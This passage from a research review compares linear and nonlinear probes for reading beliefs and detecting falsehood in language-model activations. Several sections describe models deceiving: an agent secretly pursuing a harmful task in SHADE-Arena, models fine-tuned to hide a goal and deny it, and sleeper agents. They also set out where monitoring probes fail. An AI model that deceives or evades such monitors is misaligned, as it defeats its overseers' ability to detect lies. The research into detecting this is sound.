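Sarfati and colleagues also tested how the model revises a belief when the evidence changes. They gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value. During this time, the activations left the region for the first distribution, passed through a region of high uncertainty and settled in the region for the second.

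The researchers compared this with a Bayesian observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. Such an observer averages over everything seen so far. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, it would expect a mean of

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

and a standard deviation of about 196. Llama adapted much faster. This doesn't make it a worse reasoner, because an observer who allows for sudden changes would also discount the older numbers. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adapted more quickly to the later switches, so it may have inferred that switches were part of the pattern.

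### Steering along the chord or the curve

To steer a belief, the simplest approach is to move the activation in a straight line. To change a mean of 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues took activations from the last layer and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

h′ = h + 0.5 · (average for 700 − average for 300)

This line is a chord that cuts across the bend in the curve. In the half-circle example, its midpoint is (0, 0), whereas the activation for 500 is (0, 1). At (0, 0) all five probes give a score of 0, so the activation doesn't indicate any one mean over the others. In the real model, chord steering could bring the output's mean to 500, but the output's spread became much larger than 100.

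A belief halfway between two others could be an even mixture of them or a single belief centred between them. An even mixture of bell curves centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, but the intended target was a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. When the researchers instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the averages, the output stayed close to that target.

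They also steered with the probes' weights. Moving in the fixed direction from the weights for a mean of 300 to those for a mean of 700 again distorted the output. When the direction changed along with the probe family, the spread stayed constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage in experiments on weekdays, months, letters and ages. They measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. Averaged over the four tasks, this distance was 2.8 times smaller when steering along the curve than when steering in a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly in artificial data. Straight-line steering worked about as well as curved steering on nearly flat surfaces but broke down on strongly curved ones, and the difference grew with stronger steering.

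Straight-line steering can still work on beliefs about ordinary prose. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings moved along smooth paths on a low-dimensional surface. Linear probes predicted them, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, from activations taken before the model had seen the question. Adding a mean-difference vector at a single layer was enough to change a rating, but it also changed related ones. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger.

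### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Steering may produce exactly the right output without installing the right belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish what a belief predicts from how much evidence it reflects. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have any bias. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

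Li and colleagues tested how firmly models hold their beliefs by adding new tosses and measuring how far the predictions moved. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a list of 64 tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new ones. The same tosses summarized as counts had as much influence as 9 to 151 new ones. An ideal observer would give either format the weight of 64 tosses. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, both formats had as much influence as 58 to 67 new tosses.

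Steering produced especially fragile beliefs. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers added a direction to the activations that made the model's prediction match its prediction for a list of coin tosses with more heads. Sixteen new tosses erased the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Matching the output distribution, as in the experiments with bell curves, therefore only partly tests whether an intervention has reproduced a belief.

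### From belief states to belief in facts

These experiments concern a model's beliefs about a hidden state, the mean of a list or the mood of a story, which it forms from its prompt. None of them tests how strongly a model believes a fact learned in training or gives it a reason to hide what it believes. In the bell-curve experiments, the model's output already showed the belief, so the probes did not reveal anything hidden.

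The theory also gives little reason to expect a curve for a yes-no question. The probabilities of three possibilities fill a triangle, but a yes-no question has only two possibilities, so its probabilities fill a line segment from 0 to 1. If a model encoded its confidence in a statement the way transformers encode the states of Mess3, that confidence would lie along a straight direction, and a linear probe could read it.

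## Do more flexible classifiers find truth that linear probes miss?

Researchers can look directly for knowledge that linear probes miss by training a more flexible classifier on the same activations. If it does much better, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can't capture. In tests from 2025 and 2026 where researchers carefully tuned both kinds of probe, curved boundaries raised the AUROC by between 0 and about 0.03. Probes that combine many tokens and layers gained more, though not on every model, and those gains don't necessarily come from curved boundaries.

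### How flexible probes work

A multilayer probe is a small neural network. With one hidden layer of m units, it computes

score = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h, using one row of the matrix W₁ as its weights. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and w₂ combines the results in another weighted sum. Each unit can add a bend to the boundary between true and false, so a probe with enough units can form a boundary of almost any shape.

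A polynomial probe adds products of the activation's entries to the linear score. The simplest version is quadratic and uses pairs:

score = Σ w_i h_i + Σ q_ij h_i h_j + b

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≤ j.

A kernel probe compares a new activation with the labelled training examples:

score = α₁y₁k(x₁, h) + … + α_N y_N k(x_N, h) + b

Here x_i is a training activation, y_i is +1 if its statement is true and −1 if it is false, and α_i is a weight of zero or more. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x_i − h‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. A support vector machine (SVM) is the usual method for choosing the weights.

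An attention-pooling probe reads every token of a reply:

score = Σ a_t (v·h_t) + b, with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_s)

The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much each token counts. Suppose one token in a 50-token reply has a score of 10 and the rest have 0. A plain average gives 0.2. If q·h is 5 at that token and 0 elsewhere, the token gets a weight of about 0.75, and the pooled score is 7.5. The evidence at each token still lies along the direction v, so such a probe can beat a linear probe that reads only the last token even if the model encodes truth linearly.

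In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested two larger probes that combine activations across tokens and layers. Their axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across the tokens and then across six layers. Their covariance probe joins the activations from the six layers, reduces them to 64 numbers per token, and uses the averages and covariances of those numbers across tokens. The covariances are computed from products of those numbers, so this probe is partly polynomial.

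The table gives the number of trainable parameters for activations with 4,096 entries.

| Probe | Reads | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One activation | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Attention pooling | All tokens, one layer | 2d + 1 | 8,193 |
| Multilayer, 256 hidden units | One activation | 256d + 513 | 1,049,089 |
| Covariance | Many tokens, six layers | 768d + 33,153 | 3,178,881 |
| Axial | Many tokens, six layers | 256d + 6,299,393 | 7,347,969 |
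| Quadratic | One activation | d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 | 8,394,753 |

A kernel probe has no fixed size, because it stores every training example that has a non-zero weight. With 10,000 such examples, it would store about 41 million numbers.

### The exclusive-or pattern

The square arrangement from earlier sections is the standard case where linear probes fail. Suppose an activation contains two values, a and b, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label follows the exclusive-or pattern, y = ab, so it is positive when a and b agree and negative otherwise.

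A linear probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c. The two positive examples score c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂), and the two negative ones score c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂), so both pairs are centred on c. With weights of 2 and 1 and c = 0, for example, the positives score 3 and −3 and the negatives score 1 and −1. One positive scores higher than both negatives and the other scores lower than both, so the positive scores higher in two of the four pairings of a positive with a negative. Other weights give the same total, counting a tie as half, so every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5.

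This failure may not show up in the probe's accuracy. The score a + b with a cutoff of 1 classifies three of the four combinations correctly, so the probe is 75% accurate even though its ranking is no better than guessing.

The product ab has an AUROC of 1, and a quadratic probe needs only that one term. A multilayer probe needs two hidden units, because

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

for all four combinations. A kernel probe that stores the four points with equal weights and γ = 0.25 scores the positives about 0.40 and the negatives about −0.40. An attention-pooling probe with only one token to read is the same as a linear probe, so it fails.

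A quadratic probe on a real activation has to find the useful product among more than 8 million. Some of the others will match the training labels by chance, which is one reason a flexible probe can do worse than a linear one even when it could represent the right answer.

### When the probe does the model's work

A flexible probe may combine facts that the model has stored only separately, as the negated statements showed. If a represents whether the city and country match, and b represents whether the statement is affirmative or negated, a quadratic probe could itself compute the product ab.

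With enough parameters and data, a probe could recover the words of a question from the activations and learn to answer it. Such a probe would be of little use for ELK, because its answers would rely only on what it learned from its training labels.

Ruling out nonlinear probes altogether would still be too strict. The model's own feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, so a later layer may be able to use a combination of activations that no linear probe can read.

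One remedy is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. It gives each word a random label and keeps that label fixed wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a multilayer probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 94% and 60%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the activations, because that probe could not have done so well by memorising.

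Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a random-label test of this kind on their linear probes and got an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003. A result at chance is evidence against leaks between the training and test data. But if each example gets its own random label, even the most powerful probe can only guess on new examples, so the test doesn't rule out anything the probe might be computing. Hewitt and Liang's version does measure the capacity to memorise, but it wouldn't expose a probe that computes the product ab, because a probe can compute that by applying a rule, without memorising anything.

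Interventions are a stronger test, though they are harder to interpret for a nonlinear probe. Flipping the sign of either a or b flips the sign of ab, but it would also flip the answer of a model that combines the two only in a later layer. The experiment would therefore show that the model uses a and b, but not that it has already combined them. When ab has its own direction, researchers can intervene on that direction without changing a or b.

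### Othello and the wrong labels

The Othello model described earlier is the best-known case of apparent nonlinearity. The researchers' labels caused it by creating an exclusive-or pattern. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model in 2022, labelled the stones by colour, and found that multilayer probes did much better than linear ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead, and linear probes succeeded.

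The two sets of labels differ by a sign that depends on whose turn it is. Let o be +1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The stone is black when ot = +1 and white when ot = −1. A linear probe that reads o perfectly therefore gets the colour right on black's turns and wrong on white's. A multilayer probe can learn to multiply o by t, which gives the colour on every turn. The colour itself is of little use to the model, because the legal moves depend only on which stones belong to the player about to move.

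A multilayer probe may therefore outperform a linear one for at least two reasons. The model may encode the property along a curve, or it may encode a related property along a straight direction, from which the multilayer probe computes the first. For truth, the related property might be whether a reply matches what the prompt calls for, as in the experiments on lies to rivals.

### Curved boundaries on a single activation

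The cleanest comparison gives both classifiers the same activation. Lee, Seo and Lim did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other two contained replies in conversations. The researchers supplied the answers instead of having the models generate them. Each probe used the activation at the last token, from whichever layer worked best, and was tested with five-fold cross-validation.

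Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights and a network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same layer, both had an average AUROC of 0.952. Their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002 across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

The strength of the penalty affected scores more than the shape of the boundary did. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a multilayer probe scored 0.950, while a linear probe scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one. A researcher who tried only the weak penalty might have concluded that the models encode truth nonlinearly.

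The paper's abstract reports that logistic regression matched or beat twelve alternative designs. This is weaker evidence against curvature than it seems. One of the twelve aligns activations from one dataset with those from another, so it has no score within a single dataset. The other eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, but most of them changed the classifier's input rather than the shape of its boundary. For example, one reduced each answer to 12 numbers describing how the activation's length changes through the layers. It scored 0.773, probably because this reduction discards most of the activation.

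Lee, Seo and Lim also argue that the signal is overwhelmingly a mean shift, a difference between the average activations of the two classes. When they removed that difference, the AUROC fell to 0.499. A linear classifier has to fail in this way whatever else the activations contain, for the same reason that LEACE works. Only a nonlinear probe fitted to the altered activations could show whether any signal remained.

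Their conclusions may not hold for text that a model generates itself. They cite Liang and Wang (2025), who found that multilayer probes detected hallucinated tokens in free-form text better than linear ones, and attribute the disagreement to the difference in setting.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of boundaries on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Linear probes separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. On nine of the models, they compared the linear probe with a kernel SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the closest training examples) and three other methods. Every method came within 0.02 of the linear probe.

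One of those methods, which assigns each answer to the class with the closer average activation, is equivalent to a mean-difference probe and needs few labels. On GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples, 90% of what it achieved with all the data. On Qwen2-7B with 400 labels, it beat logistic regression by 0.907 to 0.894. Dividing each class into two or three clusters lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, whereas two clusters per class should have improved performance if the classes had formed an exclusive-or pattern.

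However, Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions, choosing those that vary most strongly with the label. In the exclusive-or example, neither a nor b correlates with ab, so this step would probably discard both. The finding that simple boundaries are enough therefore applies to the part of the activation that a linear method had already selected. Using more dimensions within that part didn't help. On GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

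The strongest evidence that a curved boundary helps comes from *Telling FIBS*. Its training set contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and in half of them the assistant's last reply contradicts something established earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted linear and multilayer probes at six layers of the open model Qwen3.5-397B. On held-out conversations from the same sources, the linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 and the multilayer probes 0.956.

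The gap may come from the design of the data. About three quarters of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie if the earlier answer was false, and "No" is a lie if it was true. Whether the last reply is honest therefore depends on the combination of two simpler facts, whether the earlier answer was true and whether the reply is "Yes", as in the exclusive-or example. The linear probes' high score suggests that the model had mostly computed this combination and represented it along a separate direction. The multilayer probes may have gained by completing the combination at layers where the model hadn't finished it.

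Some of the gap may also come from training. Errors for both the linear and multilayer probes were still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried. On Kimi K3, another large open model, multilayer probes with the settings chosen for Qwen scored 0.917, slightly below the linear probes' 0.923. With the best settings for Kimi K3, they scored 0.946.

In other comparisons, linear probes do so well that a nonlinear probe could hardly improve on them. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then tested whether linear and multilayer probes could tell the two copies' activations apart. The linear probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.9997 on all five models.

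These scores don't show that the probes detected honesty. In a control experiment, fine-tuning changed the activations in a way that probes could detect with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari found that this change was largely but not entirely separate from the signal related to honesty. Zolfaghari also doesn't claim that the copies trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones.

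The choice between linear and nonlinear probes has also made little difference in training that uses probe scores to change a model's behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, any one of which could flag a token as harmful. The two gave similar trade-offs between reducing harmful replies and preserving the model's general abilities.

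### Pooling over tokens and layers

The largest gains in *Telling FIBS* came from probes that read more of the conversation. The covariance and axial probes read all the tokens of the last exchange at six layers, whereas the linear and multilayer probes read one token at a time. On held-out data for Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and the axial probe 0.998, compared with 0.956 for the multilayer probes.

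Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in the answer once as "No" and once as "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. For the linear and multilayer probes, they averaged the scores from all six layers.

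The table compares each probe's performance on familiar data with the share of steps it catches on SHADE-Arena, counting every step from the first sign of the secret task onwards. Each probe's cutoff allows 1% false positives.

| Probe | Kimi K3: AUROC, familiar data | Kimi K3: steps caught | Nemotron-3 Ultra: AUROC, familiar data | Nemotron-3 Ultra: steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.923 | 16.4% | 0.969 | 45.6% |
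| Multilayer | 0.917 | 30.5% | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 0.999 | 64.5% | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Axial | 0.999 | 61.2% | 0.999 | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the probes that pool tokens and layers caught about four times as many steps as the linear ones. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the linear probes caught more, even though the pooling probes were almost perfect on data like their training set. A higher score on such data is therefore a poor guide to which probe will work better on a new task.

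The amount of training data may matter as much as the probe's flexibility. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to about 153,000 conversations raised the multilayer probes' AUROC on Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs by 0.175 and the linear probes' by 0.007. A comparison on the smaller set would have shown the multilayer probes performing far worse than the linear ones.

Pooling made less difference on lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a secret goal and deny it. A denial counted as a lie if the model had the goal it denied and as honest if it didn't. After the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?", the median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear probes, 0.89 for the multilayer ones, 0.90 for the covariance probe and 0.91 for the axial probe. The gap between the model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" also had a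 median AUROC of 0.91, so none of the probes clearly improved on the model's output.

The follow-up question may partly replace pooling by prompting the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where a linear probe can read it. Without the question, the probe has to gather that information. When the researchers dropped the question and applied probes directly to denials from seven of the models, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for linear probes on single layers. However, this test also left the model's written reasoning in view, so the missing question was not the only difference.

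Pooling can also make a cutoff more reliable. Kimi K3 sometimes gives false answers to politically sensitive questions about China, and all four kinds of probe ranked these answers above truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. With cutoffs set to allow 5% false positives on the original training sources, the covariance and axial probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest one. The multilayer probes flagged 43% of the deceptive answers, and the linear probes flagged 17%. As in the earlier Qwen3-0.6B example, the linear probes ranked the answers well but used the wrong cutoff.

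None of these comparisons isolates the reason for the gain, because the covariance and axial probes read more tokens, combine layers in a learned way and apply nonlinear functions, all at once. Lee, Seo and Lim provide a partial check by also testing a published probe that uses attention across layers at a single token. It scored 0.928, compared with 0.952 for a linear probe on the best layer, although it was trained on a slightly smaller share of the data. Averaging the scores of linear probes on five layers gave 0.954. In that setting, combining layers added little, and using attention to combine them did not help.

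### New datasets and new wording

More flexible classifiers have rarely solved the problem of transfer to new data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the probe that could use products of activation entries did worse than logistic regression on new kinds of deception. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that leading hallucination detectors owed much of their performance on one benchmark to an accidental pattern in the data. Once the researchers controlled for it, the detectors did no better than linear probes, and all the methods performed close to chance on new datasets.

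Linear probes can fail just as badly. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised it to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Lee, Seo and Lim took the mean-difference direction from prewritten TruthfulQA answers and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe tested on the prewritten answers. The best directions for the two kinds of answer were almost at right angles to each other. As with negation and sycophancy, the best-supported remedy is more relevant training data rather than a more flexible probe.

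For four of the five models, Zolfaghari's linear probes worked almost as well on new subjects as on the original ones, but they fell close to chance on paraphrases of the original questions. The activations may no longer have separated the two groups, or may have separated them along a different direction.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by training new probes on the altered text. They changed true and false statements by adding typing errors, inserting negations, reversing the word order or translating them into French or Spanish. For each version, they fitted a linear probe and a three-layer neural network and tested both on held-out statements with the same alteration. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model.

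On the original statements, both probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, both lost performance at almost the same rate, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, where 0 would mean no loss. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true gave a steeper decline, with a slope of −0.64.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. The comparison of probes supports a narrower conclusion. With unfamiliar wording, the neural network's performance fell at least as much as the linear probe's, though it should have fallen less if the wording had only bent the boundary between true and false. The information was therefore either weaker in the activations or too complicated for both probes to learn from the available examples. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the decline,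 because on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the network's performance also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly.

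## Can dimension, curvature or paths through the layers reveal falsehood?

Researchers can measure the shape of the activations around a given activation, or the path it takes from layer to layer, instead of fitting a more flexible classifier to it. These measures separate true from false answers on some datasets, but few studies have compared them with a linear probe on the same data. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison. Its path classifier scored about 6 percentage points higher than a linear probe on new datasets, on average, but most of that gain came from two test sets.

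### Local intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent ways they can vary. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although locating each one in a room takes three coordinates. Local intrinsic dimension is the same quantity around a single point, and researchers estimate it from the distances to that point's nearest neighbours.

The estimate depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. If Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_T are the distances to the T nearest neighbours in increasing order, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of m that makes these distances most probable) is

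m = (T − 1) / [log(Q_T/Q₁) + log(Q_T/Q₂) + … + log(Q_T/Q_{T−1})]

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The natural logarithms of 4/1, 4/2 and 4/3 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, so the estimated dimension is m = 3/2.37, or about 1.3. Distances of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, which are typical of a plane, give about 2.5. Both estimates are too high because there are so few neighbours. With 500 evenly spaced neighbours, the first estimate would fall to 1.01.

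In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) used the local intrinsic dimension of activations to predict whether Llama-2's answers were correct. They expected correct answers to have a lower dimension because such answers resemble natural text, while wrong answers mix a human-written prompt with less natural text from the model. They generated 2,000 answers for each of four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, CoQA, HotpotQA and TydiQA) and took the last token's activation from a middle layer. They estimated the dimension around each activation from 500 neighbours, without using correctness labels. In a sample from TriviaQA, the average dimension was 9.4 for correct answers and 12.4 for wrong ones.

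The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets for prompts without worked examples. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers to the same question.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension, corrected for uneven density | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Trained multilayer classifier | 0.614 | 0.618 |
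| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

The advantage over semantic entropy mostly disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. On HotpotQA with the 13B model, semantic entropy then scored slightly higher, 0.781 to 0.769.

Yin and colleagues didn't test a linear probe, and the trained classifier they used instead was weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B. *HD-NDEs* (2025), a later study of hallucination detectors, got 0.80 from the same kind of classifier on the same model and dataset, although it used pairs of answers chosen to differ greatly in wording. Beating the weaker classifier therefore doesn't show that dimension adds anything to a well-tuned linear probe.

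The estimate can also be high when the true dimension is low. Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 10, 11, 12 and 13, all in the same direction, so that all five points lie on one line. The formula gives a dimension of 5.9, because the distances are large compared with the gaps between them. The measure may therefore partly detect activations that are far from all the others. This would fit another result from Yin and colleagues, that prediction improved as they used more neighbours and was best when the neighbours made up nearly the whole dataset. A measure that depended only on local structure should get worse as the neighbourhood grows.

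A wrong answer could produce an isolated activation, but so could an unusual question or an unusually long answer. Yin and colleagues did not control for answer length in their main results. Length could also affect the labels, because they counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer could count as wrong. They did not test whether dimension still predicts correctness among answers with the same length and semantic entropy.

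Later work has made intrinsic dimension harder to interpret. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 entries. Models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was weak. Yin and colleagues had found the opposite tendency when fine-tuning Llama-2 to follow instructions. The dimension rose during training, and temporary drops in accuracy coincided with drops in dimension. The two to eight dimensions that Cho and colleagues reported are a different quantity, since they count the directions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. In image generators, *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) found inflated dimensions in hallucinated images, although detection depended heavily on one setting of the estimator.

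### The curvature of a path through the layers

A token's activations at successive layers form a path h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. The step from one layer to the next is Δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, and the turning angle θ between two steps satisfies

cos θ = (Δ₀·Δ₁) / (‖Δ₀‖ ‖Δ₁‖)

For the points (0, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 4), the steps are (5, 0) and (3, 4), each of length 5. The cosine of the angle between them is 15/25 = 0.6, so the path turns by about 53°.

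Curvature also takes step length into account, because the same turn is gentler when it is spread over a longer distance. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, uses the formula

κ = √(‖a‖²‖v‖² − (a·v)²) / ‖v‖³

When the two steps have equal length, v can be their average and a the difference between them. In the example, v = (4, 2) and a = (−2, 4), which gives a curvature of about 0.22. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 leaves the angle at 53° but reduces the curvature to 0.022.

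Manson recorded activations after every attention and feed-forward block, which doubles the number of points on each path. The activations came from the running total before normalisation, since normalising would discard differences in length. Manson also measured distances by how much a change in the activation would alter the model's scores for possible next words. The main measure, which Manson calls semantic surface area, is

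A′ = Σ (S_i + γκ_i)

where S_i is the length of step i and γ is a weight, set to 1. It is not an area in the usual sense but a sum of lengths and curvatures. In the three-point example it equals 5 + 5 + 0.22, so it is almost entirely length. In Manson's data, the total had a correlation above 0.99 with the contributions of both step length and curvature, so combining them added little.

The paper's subtitle refers to sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Earlier work had detected them with linear probes at over 98% accuracy, and Manson argues that this may have been possible only because the behaviour was inserted artificially. The study tested two small ordinary models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, rather than sleeper agents, and did not fit a linear probe. Each model answered a question about whether the assistant should disclose an earlier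 recommendation. Five versions of the prompt gave the assistant different private thoughts, from honest to malicious, and each model answered each version 100 times. Three other language models rated how transparent the responses were.

All three raters agreed on 47 of LLaMA's responses to the deceptive version of the prompt. The average surface area was 1,276 for the 40 responses with low transparency, 2,971 for the five with medium transparency and 2,396 for the two with high transparency. The least transparent responses therefore had the smallest average surface area, although one would expect a larger one if deception required a more complicated path. Manson emphasises a result on Gemma (p = 0.048) that compares 60 low-transparency responses with only three medium-transparency ones.

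Manson divided surface area by response length, so length alone probably does not explain the differences. But the raters judged only the visible text, so the measure predicts something anyone could read from the response. The experiment does not show that curvature reveals hidden knowledge or that it succeeds where a linear probe fails.

Damirchi and colleagues tested several fixed measures of a path through the layers, including step length, curvature and total length, on four benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Of these, step length best predicted whether an answer was correct. But no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. These measures reduce each path to a few magnitudes and discard the directions in which it moves.

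### Learning from the changes between layers

Damirchi and colleagues appended each candidate answer to its question and recorded the change in every token's activation at every layer, which gives 640 vectors for 20 tokens and 32 layers. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, to process these vectors in order and predict whether the answer was correct. The linear probe used only the last token's activation at the middle layer.

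On Llama-3.1-8B, an LSTM and a linear probe were each trained on one dataset at a time and tested on eight others. Averaged over eight training sets, accuracy on the new datasets was 70.3% for the LSTM and 64.6% for the linear probe. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference, because using the best layer instead of the middle one raised the linear probe's average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

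However, the gain was uneven. The LSTM did better in 38 of the 64 transfers and worse in 26. Two test sets, StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) and BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage), account for about 90% of the average gain. Strangely, the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ after training on science questions from ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Something in the format of the examples may have made that transfer unusually easy.

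The table shows which parts of the method mattered. It gives the average accuracy on new datasets after training on each of three science datasets.

| Classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one activation | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| Neural network on the changes, ignoring order | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| LSTM on the changes | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
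| LSTM on the activations themselves | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |

Using changes in activations instead of the activations themselves helped only after training on OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest this is because OpenBookQA's prompts include a paragraph of facts, whose wording the LSTM can rely on when it reads raw activations. Reading several layers helped more consistently. An LSTM that read every token at a single layer did about as well as the linear probe, while one that read only the last token at every layer reached 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge and 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy.

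Each change is the difference between two activations, so the changes contain no information that the activations lack. A linear probe on several layers could use those differences too, but Damirchi and colleagues did not test one. Their method clearly improves on a linear probe on one activation, but the experiment changed several things at once, as with the pooling probes in *Telling FIBS*. The advantage may come from using more layers and tokens rather than from the shape of the path.

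The LSTM may also have learned to recognise plausible wording or answer length. Longer answers produce longer sequences, and the study reports no control for length. The datasets supplied the answers, so the experiment tested whether activations can be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not whether a model was concealing anything.

### Following a statement from token to token

A path can also run from one token to the next within a single layer. This may help when a false word appears early in a statement, because the activation at the last token may barely reflect it. *HD-NDEs* models such paths with neural differential equations, in which a neural network f determines how a hidden state z changes:

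dz/dt = f(t, z)

In the simplest approximation, each step adds the network's output to the current state: z_{t+1} = z_t + f(t, z_t). In one variant, the change also depends on the activation at each new token, and another variant adds random noise. A linear layer then predicts from the resulting states whether the statement is false.

The method outperformed earlier trained classifiers most on pairs of true and false statements that differed by only a few words, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Its average AUROC on these pairs was more than 0.14 higher across six models. When trained on companies, scientific facts and cities and tested on inventions, the three versions of the method had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for the earlier classifiers.

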